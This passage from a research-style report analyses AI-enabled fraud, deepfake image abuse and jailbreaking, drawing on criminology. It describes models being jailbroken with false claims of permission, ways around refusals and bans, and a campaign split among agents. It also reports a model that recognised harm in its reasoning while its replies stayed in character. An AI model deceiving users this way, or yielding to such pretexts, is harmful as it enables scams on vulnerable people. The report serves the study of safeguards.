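| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts or expert rules | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human or expert help | 43–81% | 56% |

For the 2024 experiment, the researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for information about each person in the automated group, wrote a profile of them and composed an email based on it. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

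Each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click changed the result by about four percentage points. The human experts also wrote a single email for their whole group of similar people, while the AI tailored an email to each person. Matching the experts on these terms is a lower standard than matching experts who researched every target. Participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made the AI's task easier.

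Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when attackers target a large audience, provided that they recover the cost of developing the tool. This cost affects who benefits, because someone who can only paste a request into a chatbot couldn't build the tool themselves, as the researchers did, and would have to get it from somebody else or have an agent build it.

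Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written scam emails on older people, who lose a great deal of money to online fraud. They first asked six leading models for scam messages, using plain requests and simple jailbreaks. Claude and GPT-5 were the least willing to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one approach. The researchers then sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank stopped it.

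The experiment shows that jailbroken chatbots can write emails that deceive some older people. It didn't compare these with human-written emails, so it can't show that the chatbots made anyone more likely to click. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Many frauds depend on weeks of conversation, which experiments with a single email do not test. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange text messages with two partners for a week. The participants thought both were human, but one was an AI agent that imitated typing delays and small mistakes. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported trusting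 the AI more.

The humans in this comparison were university staff with six hours' training, while real romance scammers practise for months. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, which could account for some of the gap. The result is weak evidence that AI is better than a professional scammer, but fairly good evidence that it can keep up a false identity for a week, which is what a scammer has to do for most of a romance scam.

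### New fraudsters or fewer workers?

Much of the work in romance scams is forced labor. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups hold workers and force them to befriend strangers online. Of the 145, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. The other 13% persuaded victims to hand over money, laundered it and managed the business.

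If AI took over the work of the 87%, far fewer people would commit this fraud, even if the number of victims rose. This is the opposite of the first prediction, which was that easier offences would draw in more people. The remaining offenders would also be more skilled on average, because the compounds already assign their most experienced staff to the final stage, when victims hand over their savings.

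AI had barely begun to replace scam workers when the researchers finished their interviews in 2025. All 34 insiders they asked about AI from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Some compounds were testing whether one worker could handle several victims at once. No compound was reported to have automated the whole scam. Insiders said the main reason was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

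AI therefore reduces C by different amounts for different offenders. A compound with captive workers saves little, while someone who does all the work alone in the evenings may save a great deal. The reduction in C alone should help lone fraudsters catch up with organised groups, although those groups keep their advantage in collecting and laundering the money.

The interviews also support part of the prediction about language. Workers used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. This let existing groups reach victims they couldn't talk to before, without any new group entering the trade. The workers rarely needed a jailbreak to do this. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular content filters, which flagged none of them.

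Scam call centres seem to be using AI in much the same way. Group-IB, a security company that monitors criminal forums and chat groups, describes one product that analyses live calls, suggests persuasive replies to the caller and measures each caller's performance. Synthetic voices handle some first contacts, but people still take over at the critical stages. Group-IB also found advertisements for "AI video actors", who appear in fake video calls, so AI is creating some criminal jobs as well as removing others. Coaching may let a centre hire less skilled callers, who would be new to fraud but working for an existing group.

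The fraud case in Anthropic's September 2026 publication shows how far AI can replace the people needed to run a fraud. An app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as entirely human, although Claude wrote the messages for most of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep chatting. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in that time. It would have taken about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours a day, to send as many.

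The studio still hired people, with about one human profile for every three AI ones. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude could not do. Another AI model suggested their replies. The workers may well have been new to fraud, but the people in charge were professional software developers who knew how to hide parts of the apps from the app stores' reviewers.

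Anthropic's safeguards did little to stop the conversations. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments. In a few cases, the model's reasoning identified the harm, including when users had disclosed a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character. The studio needed almost no jailbreaking, so better refusals would not have stopped it unless the model also had information about how the app made money.

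Anthropic compares the studio with a 2025 case in which someone ran a Telegram chatbot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. Such a service offers newcomers a clearer route into fraud, because its customers need neither fluent English nor their own AI software, though they still need a way to get paid.

### A lone fraudster with a jailbroken model

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker with no staff, whose files the company found exposed in May 2026. He posed as a patriotic veteran and ran a Telegram channel for American conservatives and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers, whom he referred to by a Russian slang word for people who are easy to cheat.

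He jailbroke Google's Gemini by falsely claiming to have permission. The model then wrote posts in the veteran's voice, set up servers, tested stolen API keys and guessed variations on victims' passwords. Trend Micro thinks this would previously have taken a team of writers, social media managers, technicians and programmers. He used 73 API keys, most of them probably stolen, so the model cost him almost nothing and his C, in Herley's terms, was close to zero.

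The jailbreak gave an existing offender more capacity and better English, although the case looks like an ideal example of a jailbreak turning a low-skilled person into a fraudster. He had opened the channel in February 2021, and for more than four years he filled it with other people's posts promoting dubious cryptocurrencies, and later with links to news stories. He began using AI in September 2025.

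His English still caused problems. One night he left the system running and woke to find that it had posted every 20 minutes, with Russian slang in some of the posts. Gemini fixed the schedule when he complained. He could at least see that a supposed American veteran should not use Russian slang or post all night.

Despite all this help, he seems to have made little money. He planned a pump-and-dump scheme, which involves hyping an asset to raise its price and then selling it to the people who believed the hype. The scheme was disrupted before it brought in a meaningful return, and his themed chatbot was not working when Trend Micro examined it. AI had removed the work of producing content, but he still needed followers who would trust him with their money.

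These cases are good evidence that established fraudsters use AI, but not that new fraudsters are rare, because they come from investigators, who would probably never notice a beginner who cheats three people with an ordinary chatbot. Hughes and colleagues provide some independent support for the pattern in these cases, since they also found that AI mainly affected schemes that were already heavily automated, including social media bots and some romance scams. But they studied forums, so they would also miss a beginner who never posted.

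### What the loss figures can show

Official statistics cover far more victims than any investigation. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints reporting losses of $20.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Complaints rose 17% from 2024 and losses rose 26%. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion, which AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts at about 60% more than in 2024.

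The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that more than 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, which is only about 7% of all money lost to investment scams.

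The FBI says the AI figures may be too low. Victims of romance scams, for example, usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the messages they received. The figures could also include cases where AI had no part in the deception, such as a fake investment in an AI company. 2025 was the first year of counting, so there are no earlier figures to compare these with.

Even a perfect count of AI-related losses would be little evidence of who the offenders are, since one offender can have thousands of victims. If each of the 25,000 people who talked to the dating-app personas had complained to the FBI, a single company would have generated more complaints than the FBI linked to AI in all of 2025. Losses can also rise because the same offenders find richer victims or take more money from each one.

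The figures are also a poor test of the language prediction, which compares scams in different languages, because most reports to the FBI come from Americans. A test would also need to distinguish new groups from old groups working in new languages. The Southeast Asian compounds show that old groups can start working in new languages without new groups appearing.

Researchers could learn more from arrests, payment accounts and AI providers' records if these showed how long each offender had been active. Arrests alone could be misleading. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams, and those few may not be typical.

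### Crowding and warier victims

Cheap conversations attract scammers only while enough people still pay. Suppose again that one person in 1,000 pays, and that each payer is worth $2,000. If a conversation costs $20, the scammer loses an average of $18 on each one. If it costs $0.20, the scammer makes an average of $1.80, which gives others a reason to join in. They approach the same people, some of whom have already lost their savings or learned to be suspicious. If the share who pay falls to one in 10,000, the average conversation brings in only the $0.20 it costs.

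Crowding should drive out the least capable fraudsters first. Even at $0.20 per conversation, a beginner who can get only $200 from each payer needs about one person in 1,000 to pay just to cover costs. A more experienced fraudster who gets $2,000 needs only about one in 10,000. The average skill of fraudsters could therefore fall when many beginners arrive and rise again as they leave.

Herley's analysis suggests that the decline can be steep. When real targets become scarcer, a scammer has to be choosier about whom to pursue and so misses more of the real ones. In one of his examples, a tenfold fall in the share of real targets cuts the number of victims by a factor of almost 24. He therefore suggested that defenders waste scammers' time with fake but plausible targets. That would work less well against a chatbot, because it costs so little to run.

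Victims who have heard of AI scams may also ask for proof that they are talking to a person. The dating-app studio had prepared for this with software that tracked which users were becoming suspicious and human workers who made the video calls that Claude had to avoid. Such wariness makes fraud harder, especially for people without accomplices. It may push lone beginners out while organised groups hire someone to appear on camera, although better live deepfakes could reduce that advantage.

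Filters can flag some scams that victims would otherwise have to spot themselves. In the 2024 phishing study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show how it would perform in a real inbox.

Hughes and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that safeguards and saturation were restraining the growth of new AI-related harms. But fraud can still do great harm when profits are low, since thousands of fraudsters who each earn very little can together ruin many people.

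### When anyone can make the picture

The crime script for a fake sexual image is much shorter than the one for fraud. The offender needs a photograph of the victim, a way to alter it and perhaps somebody to show it to, but doesn't have to win anyone's trust or move money. Altering the photograph convincingly was the step that took skill, so a tool that does it well removes most of what kept unskilled people from committing this crime.

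When sellers charged for each picture, a customer could buy that skill but still had to find a seller, pay, and tell a stranger whom they wanted to target. Prices for a related product, fake videos for fraud, give a rough idea of the cost. Group-IB found sellers asking between $5 and $50 per video, depending on quality and complexity. Even at $5 each, 20 pictures would have cost $100. That would hardly stop someone set on revenge, but it would put off many people who were merely curious or wanted to amuse their friends. The booter that accepted only Bitcoin lost most of its potential customers over a smaller obstacle.

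People with some technical ability could avoid the sellers. Hughes and colleagues describe a quick way to retrain an image model for a particular purpose on an ordinary home computer, and communities that share the results. Many people could then use one person's work, but each still had to install the model and learn to run it.

In early 2026, people used Grok's image generator to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. They did this without paying a specialist or doing any technical work. xAI had promoted the generator as allowing sexualised content with very few restrictions, and had built it into the social network X. The outcry included calls to ban X. Hughes and colleagues use the episode to distinguish harm that requires specialists to adapt a model from harm that a public tool makes possible as soon as it is released.

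Much of this involved no jailbreaking, because the generator had very few restrictions. The episode is therefore evidence about what happens when misuse takes almost no skill, for whatever reason. It supports the idea that weak safeguards on a popular product can matter more than clever ways around strong ones.

It probably also brought in people who had never made such an image before, because users came across the tool without looking for it. The number of images cannot confirm this, because one account can make thousands and some users may have switched from paid sellers or from models on their own computers. To count newcomers, researchers would need to know how many people took part and what they had done before.

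Motives are just as hard to infer from the output. A person might make the same picture for sexual gratification, to humiliate a woman who had annoyed them, to entertain followers or to see whether the tool would do it. The motive may matter very little to the victim once the picture is public, but it matters for prevention, because someone who was only testing the tool may stop at the first refusal, while someone with a grudge may look for another way to make the picture.

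Hughes and colleagues write that X's owner and most active communities can be argued to promote misogynistic values deliberately. If so, X gave users an approving audience as well as an easy method. The method would explain any rise in abuse under opportunity theories, while the audience would explain it under social learning theory. Both were present in this episode, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

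Crowding does not limit sexual image abuse the way it limits fraud, and even a wary victim can do little to prevent it, because the offender needs only a photograph. The provider's safeguards are therefore one of the few obstacles. Tightening them on a public tool affects all its users at once, but doesn't affect the retrained models that people already have on their own computers.

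## Where do misusers go when a jailbreak stops working?

When a developer blocks a jailbreak, some of the people who relied on it will look for another way to get what they wanted, some will wait, and some will lose interest. If nearly all of them find an equally good substitute, blocking the jailbreak achieves very little. Theories of crime differ on how likely this is. Rational choice theory predicts that only some people will bother to switch to another method, while the "hydraulic" view predicts that nearly all of them will.

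### Forms of displacement

Thomas Reppetto described five forms of crime displacement in 1976. *Step 12*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes them as crime moving to another place, time or target, or the offender switching to another method or kind of crime. Criminologists later added a sixth form, in which someone else takes the opportunity an arrested offender leaves behind.

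| What changes | A burglar | A misuser of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Tries another street | Tries another company's model, or runs an open-weight model at home |
| Time | Comes back when the patrol has gone | Waits for someone to publish a new jailbreak |
| Target | Picks a house without an alarm | Picks victims who will fall for a clumsier message |
| Method | Climbs through a window instead of forcing the door | Invents a new jailbreak, pays a supplier or uses a ready-made script |
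| Offence | Turns to shoplifting | Gives up on hacking and sells fake goods |
| Offender | Another burglar takes over the street | A rival takes over a banned seller's customers |

A misuser can make several of these changes at once. For example, someone who buys access to a jailbroken model from a criminal changes both the place and the method. The table leaves out the people who give up, though stopping them is what makes a safeguard worthwhile.

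Displacement can also leave victims better or worse off. Criminologists call it benign when, for example, a less serious crime replaces a more serious one. Displacement is probably benign when a misuser loses access to a strong agent and makes do with a weak chatbot. But if the misuser moves to a capable model on their own computer, they can do similar harm where no provider can see it.

### When the benefits spread

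A crime prevention measure sometimes also reduces crime beyond the places, people, offences or periods it covers. Clarke and Weisburd named this effect "diffusion of benefits" in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994).

Clarke and Weisburd distinguish two causes, deterrence and discouragement. Deterrence spreads when offenders overestimate their chance of getting caught. After telephone companies introduced caller ID in parts of New Jersey, annoying calls fell by about 20%, although only 1% or 2% of customers had it. Callers could not tell who had it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a university that installed a camera to watch three of its four parking lots. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 to 65 in a year, and they fell just as much in the lot the camera did not cover.

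A security measure can discourage crimes it doesn't block if offenders decide those crimes are no longer worth the effort. When London post offices put up screens to stop robbers reaching over the counter, robberies of staff and customers who were not behind the screens fell too. Robbers seem to have concluded that post offices in general had become harder to rob.

Both effects could occur with AI. Users can't see which conversations a provider's software has flagged, and some of the forum members whom Dupont and colleagues studied already worried that AI companies were informing the police. This fear might put them off every hosted chatbot, even those that do little monitoring. Someone who has tried four jailbreaks without success may also give up before finding one that works. But fear of monitoring should not put anyone off a model running on their own computer, where they know no provider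 is watching.

### How often does crime move?

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular offence harder, riskier or less rewarding. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. They found signs of displacement (crime moving elsewhere) in 26% of the checks and signs of diffusion (crime also falling beyond the measure's target) in 27%. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

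These percentages show how often researchers saw signs of movement, not how much crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers judged whether each piece of evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the numbers are a general guide. Displacement is also easy to miss. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease, who pointed out that if thwarted burglars switched to a mix of robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, even total displacement would be hidden by the normal variation in crime rates.

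Still, there are good reasons to think many offenders stop. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the early 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity after something prevented a burglary. Motorcycle thefts in Germany fell after the country required riders to wear helmets, presumably because a thief without one would attract attention, and thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that cars and bicycles don't offer the same thrill as motorcycles.

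Most of this research is about physical places, where moving takes effort. A burglar who leaves a familiar neighbourhood has to learn which houses are empty and how to get away, whereas someone who switches chatbots finds much the same text box on the next website. Displacement should therefore be more common between chatbots than between streets. Moving to an open-weight model takes more effort, because the person has to choose a model, install it and have a computer that can run it.

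### Calculating how much moved

Criminologists can estimate the amount of displacement with the weighted displacement quotient, which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced in 2003. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (2011), explain how it works. It needs crime counts from three areas, before and after a measure begins. A is the target area, B is the buffer area to which crime would most likely move, and C is a control area that shows the general trend. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the formula is

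quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose a developer improves the safeguards on one model, and monthly cases of misuse fall from 100 to 60. Misuse of the likeliest substitutes rises from 50 to 60, while misuse of unrelated models stays at 100. The numerator is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the denominator is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the quotient is −0.25. This means a quarter of the 40 cases moved to the substitutes, and the other 30 stopped or went somewhere nobody counted.

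A quotient of 0 means no displacement or diffusion. At −1, displacement cancels the whole benefit, and below −1 the intervention has done more harm than good. A positive quotient means misuse of the substitutes also fell, relative to the control.

The control matters because misuse may be growing everywhere. If the control in this example had risen from 100 to 120, the substitutes' increase from 50 to 60 would have matched the general trend, and the quotient would be 0 even though the counts for the model and its substitutes were the same.

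Counting B is the hardest part with AI. Ratcliffe and Breen warn that a badly chosen buffer area can include crime that has nothing to do with the measure. A buffer for AI is more likely to leave out displaced misuse, because a provider sees only its own users and nobody sees most people who run open-weight models at home. Suppose misuse of the substitutes rose from 50 to 90, but 30 of the 40 extra cases took place on private computers and went uncounted. The measured quotient would still be −0.25, while the true one would be −1. A developer could honestly report a 40% fall in misuse even though the measure had prevented no misuse overall.

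### What happened when police closed booters

The closest online tests come from police action against booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used five years of data on victims and the running attack totals that booters publish on their websites. They modelled the usual seasonal pattern and looked for departures from it after each police action. Vu and colleagues later studied two waves of website seizures. The table's figure for arrests comes from Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's summary of the 2019 study.

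| Action | What happened to attacks |
|---|---|
| Court cases and sentences | No consistent effect |
| Arrests | Fell for about two weeks |
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | Fell for 13 weeks |
| UK warning adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Stopped growing in the UK for about six months |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | Fell by a third for at least ten weeks |
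| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | Fell by 20–40% for about six weeks |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | Hardly changed |

Both studies compare attacks before and after events that police did not time at random, so something else could have caused part of any fall in attacks. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, also found a drop after the 2018 seizures, using traffic data from two internet providers and a major exchange point. They described the drop as only temporary and saw one booter quickly return under a new web address.

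The most detailed evidence about who moved comes from the seizures of booter sites in 2022 and 2023. More than half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all those in the second wave did, typically within two days. Customers were much slower to return, and the new addresses received 80–90% fewer visits even though they looked very similar to the old ones. Yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, and Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that it exceeded its earlier level on some measures.

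If visits to the returning sites stayed low while attacks recovered, the remaining customers must have gone to other booters or launched more attacks each. The second explanation would mean that casual customers left and heavy users stayed, as rational choice theory predicts. Vu and colleagues measured visits and attacks but didn't track individual customers, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Two major booters survived both waves and stayed at about the same level, so the displaced customers apparently didn't all go to the biggest remaining sites.

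The closure of HackForums' booter market is the best comparison for Reddit's ban on its main jailbreak community in December 2025. In both cases, a popular website removed the place where beginners could most easily find a method. A replacement booter forum opened a few months later and had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018. Several imitators then failed, and booter operators ended up advertising through separate Discord and Telegram channels, with no central meeting place. By analogy, the Reddit ban probably made jailbreaks harder for casual users to find for some months, while committed users followed them elsewhere.

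The adverts had the most promising result for their cost. For a few thousand pounds, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise, which makes a worldwide change a less likely explanation. Vu and colleagues add that the effect vanished shortly after the adverts ended, and that similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

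The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which let people register and then displayed a warning. Vu and colleagues found that, over time, police action changed how safe people felt using booters and led some operators to leave. Police could also set up fake criminal chatbots. Buyers of these chatbots already worry that sellers will cheat them, so a few police sites might create distrust well beyond the people who registered, which would be diffusion through deterrence.

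The booter results apply better to people who sell access to jailbroken models than to copied jailbreaks, which have no operator to arrest or website to seize. The results also suggest that a single fix won't reduce misuse for long, and that developers have to keep making fixes to maintain the reduction.

### Do AI safeguards work?

Hughes and colleagues, who describe their work as critical of the AI industry, were somewhat surprised to find what they call compelling evidence that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime at scale. Published jailbreaks last only days, and the repeated interruptions make it difficult to build a business on them.

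Hughes and colleagues also point to the prices of abusive images. In 2023, a forum member offered to make fake nude pictures of any woman for $1 each, or $75 for 90. People would be unlikely to pay for something a free chatbot does on request, so this trade suggests that safeguards were stopping some of them. The researchers propose tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. A rising price would suggest that the pictures had become harder to make, although it could also mean that more people wanted them.

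Cisco Talos examined attackers' own logs and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that most attackers persuaded the models to comply, usually with a simple false claim of permission, and that safeguards "accomplished little" when they did engage.

In one case, a model's refusal delayed an attack but did not prevent it. A Spanish speaker had set up an agent to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the model refused, the attacker spent a lot of time trying to change its answer, then switched to a model without the usual refusals, which did the work quickly. The agent went on to copy a database of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records from at least one app.

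Refusals in the other logs were inconsistent. One apparent beginner received a warning that unauthorised testing of a company's systems was illegal and a request for proof of permission, but could sometimes get the model to continue by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty. In another case, the model refused to run an attack program against a live website but helped to guess passwords after a short claim of ownership. Talos also describes a group that divided its campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole plan. The analysts found little or no sign that any agent had refused.

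Both findings can be true because they mostly concern different people. Talos studied people who had used AI enough to leave long records of malicious work. Someone who asked for help with an attack, was refused and gave up would leave very little for an investigator to find. Hughes and colleagues read posts by a much wider group, including people who had only asked where to find a jailbreak.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system refuses requests from 1,000 people. Of these, 900 give up, and 90 of the other 100 eventually get what they want. The safeguard stopped 91% of the people it refused, but an analyst who has logs only from the 100 who persisted would conclude that it failed 90% of the time.

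The safeguard may still have prevented much less than 91% of the harm. If the people who gave up would have caused $100 of damage each and the persistent ones $10,000 each, total damage without the safeguard would have been $1.09 million. The safeguard would have prevented $190,000 of it, or about 17%. Hughes and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that safeguards "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

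Each finding also has a weakness. Forum members who can't find a working jailbreak have a reason to complain in public, while those who have one may keep quiet to avoid losing it. Safeguards can't fully explain why there were few capable beginners, because many beginners got nothing useful even from chatbots that had no refusals. Talos sells security products and chose which cases to describe. But its observation that simple lies worked on several companies' models is hard to dismiss, and it means safeguards in mid-2026 were weaker than they needed to be.

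### Open-weight models as a substitute

The value of a refusal depends on what else the person can use. According to Hughes and colleagues, many forum members reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek refused less than American ones, while others put up with slower open-weight models.

An older open-weight model is probably good enough to write a scam letter, so a refusal from a leading chatbot prevents little. The difference in ability matters more for a long attack that requires an agent to correct its own mistakes. The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading models, so safeguards on the leading models delay the most demanding kinds of misuse by months. That may be long enough for potential victims to fix known weaknesses. These safeguards can't withhold an ability for much longer unless developers of open-weight models stop releasing their work or fall further behind.

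Investigators also lose information when a misuser moves to an open-weight model. Hughes and colleagues note that police could potentially observe what users do on hosted chatbots. A provider that bans an account after the first suspicious request may learn less than one that watches for a week, and the banned person may continue on a computer that nobody monitors. But watching lets some harmful work continue, which is hard to justify when the next answer could help the user hurt someone.

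### Different misusers, different measures

Providers need to decide which users deserve the most attention. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) challenge the assumption that an attacker's sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic analysis of attackers it has investigated. The table sorts people by motive and persistence rather than technical skill. It contains predictions from rational choice theory, and a person can move from one row to another.

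| Misuser | Likely response to a block | Measures most likely to help | Easiest way around them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Rewords the request a few times, then stops | Refusals and warnings | Another copied jailbreak |
| Impulsive | Acts only if help is available at once | Refusals on popular tools, fast bans | A popular tool with weaker safeguards |
| Profit-seeking | Compares costs and switches | Identity checks, bans, action against suppliers | Resold accounts |
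| Determined | Keeps trying, then leaves | Investigation, prosecution, protection of victims | Open-weight models and stolen access |

Curious people should be the easiest to stop. About half of the UK chatbot users who had tried to get around a refusal had done it only once. The booter adverts suggest that a timely warning could put off some of the others. But many booter users wrongly believed that they were doing nothing illegal, so the adverts gave them important new information, which a chatbot warning may not do. A person who only wants to see whether a jailbreak works may have little to fear, and hobbyists who treat jailbreaking as a game may enjoy the added difficulty. Such people do little harm if they do nothing with the answer.

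Whether the tool works at that moment matters most for an impulsive person. Some of the burglars Bennett and Wright interviewed took a failed attempt as bad luck and gave up for the day. Someone angry with a former partner may likewise calm down before finding another way to make a humiliating picture. Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than traditional cybercrime and think that it is mostly mainstream tools that make it possible. The Grok episode suggested that one popular product with weak safeguards can undo much of the benefit of strong safeguards elsewhere. Identity checks might also help, since people may be less willing to make such a picture under their own name.

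Misusers who want money will treat a ban as a business cost. On the forums, they buy resold accounts and services that help banned users return. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen more discussion of phone farms, which are racks of real mobile phones used to get around limits on accounts per device. Forum members also discuss using faked pictures to pass identity checks on social networks. These methods cost money, so checks probably push out people with small profits first. One forum seller asked $600 for an account that was meant for approved security testers and had fewer restrictions, which gives some idea of how much vetting adds to the price.

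Action against suppliers can affect many customers at once. If an AI company closes the accounts behind a criminal chatbot, all the chatbot's subscribers lose access until the operators open new accounts. Cutting off payments may work better. Vu and colleagues report that booters' revenue dropped significantly when PayPal closed their accounts, and the operators switched to cryptocurrency. An earlier booter's records showed that hardly any casual customers will bother to pay that way. The risk is that rival suppliers take over the customers, which is the sixth kind of displacement.

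Determined people will get past most refusals or go elsewhere, as the Spanish speaker did. Bans also work poorly against people who use stolen keys, as the French-speaking hacktivist did. Prosecution can stop the individual, and a provider's logs may help to convict them. The booter studies give little reason to expect prosecution to deter others, because sentences in one country did not affect attackers in another. Protecting the victims is more dependable, since an updated server resists a known attack whichever model the attacker uses.

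Prosecution is also a poor way to deal with curious or impulsive misusers, many of whom may be teenagers. Police have mostly pursued the people who run booters and tried to educate their customers. British police arrested six people who had bought attacks from one booter, LizardStresser, and visited about 50 others who had only registered with it, which is not an offence in the UK. In 2026, a crackdown backed by Europol targeted 75,000 booter users. AI companies could warn that many people much more cheaply than police could visit them, because the warnings can appear in the conversation itself.

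### The cost to legitimate users

All these measures also affect people who mean no harm. Talos calls this the central challenge for safeguards in security work, because testers who protect a company and criminals who attack it ask for much the same help. One apparently legitimate researcher in its logs used AI to produce more than 40 security findings for a private bug bounty programme. The researcher had written a document that listed the systems in scope and forbade the model to touch any others. A criminal could write the same document, and a model cannot reliably check whether it is true.

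When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are malicious, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 90 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, or about 11 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If half of the blocked misusers get the same help elsewhere, the filter prevents only 45 acts of misuse and blocks about 22 legitimate requests for each.

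Whether it is worth blocking 22 harmless questions to prevent one misuse depends on the offence. It clearly would be for a mass poisoning, but not for a rude message. The harm from wrongful blocking also depends on what happens to the people blocked. A security tester may lose an afternoon or move to an open-weight model, while someone with less technical knowledge may go without help.

Unnecessary refusals may also increase demand for jailbreaks. When people with harmless requests, such as a gory scene for a book, look for a way around a refusal, they add to the audience for published jailbreaks and have good reason to share what works. Fewer refusals of harmless requests could therefore shrink the communities that misusers copy jailbreaks from, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

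Identity checks let providers refuse approved users less often, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for security work. The checks take time, require personal information, and favour people with an employer or a professional record. A new independent tester may look much like the beginners in Talos's logs, and a novelist has no obvious credential to show.
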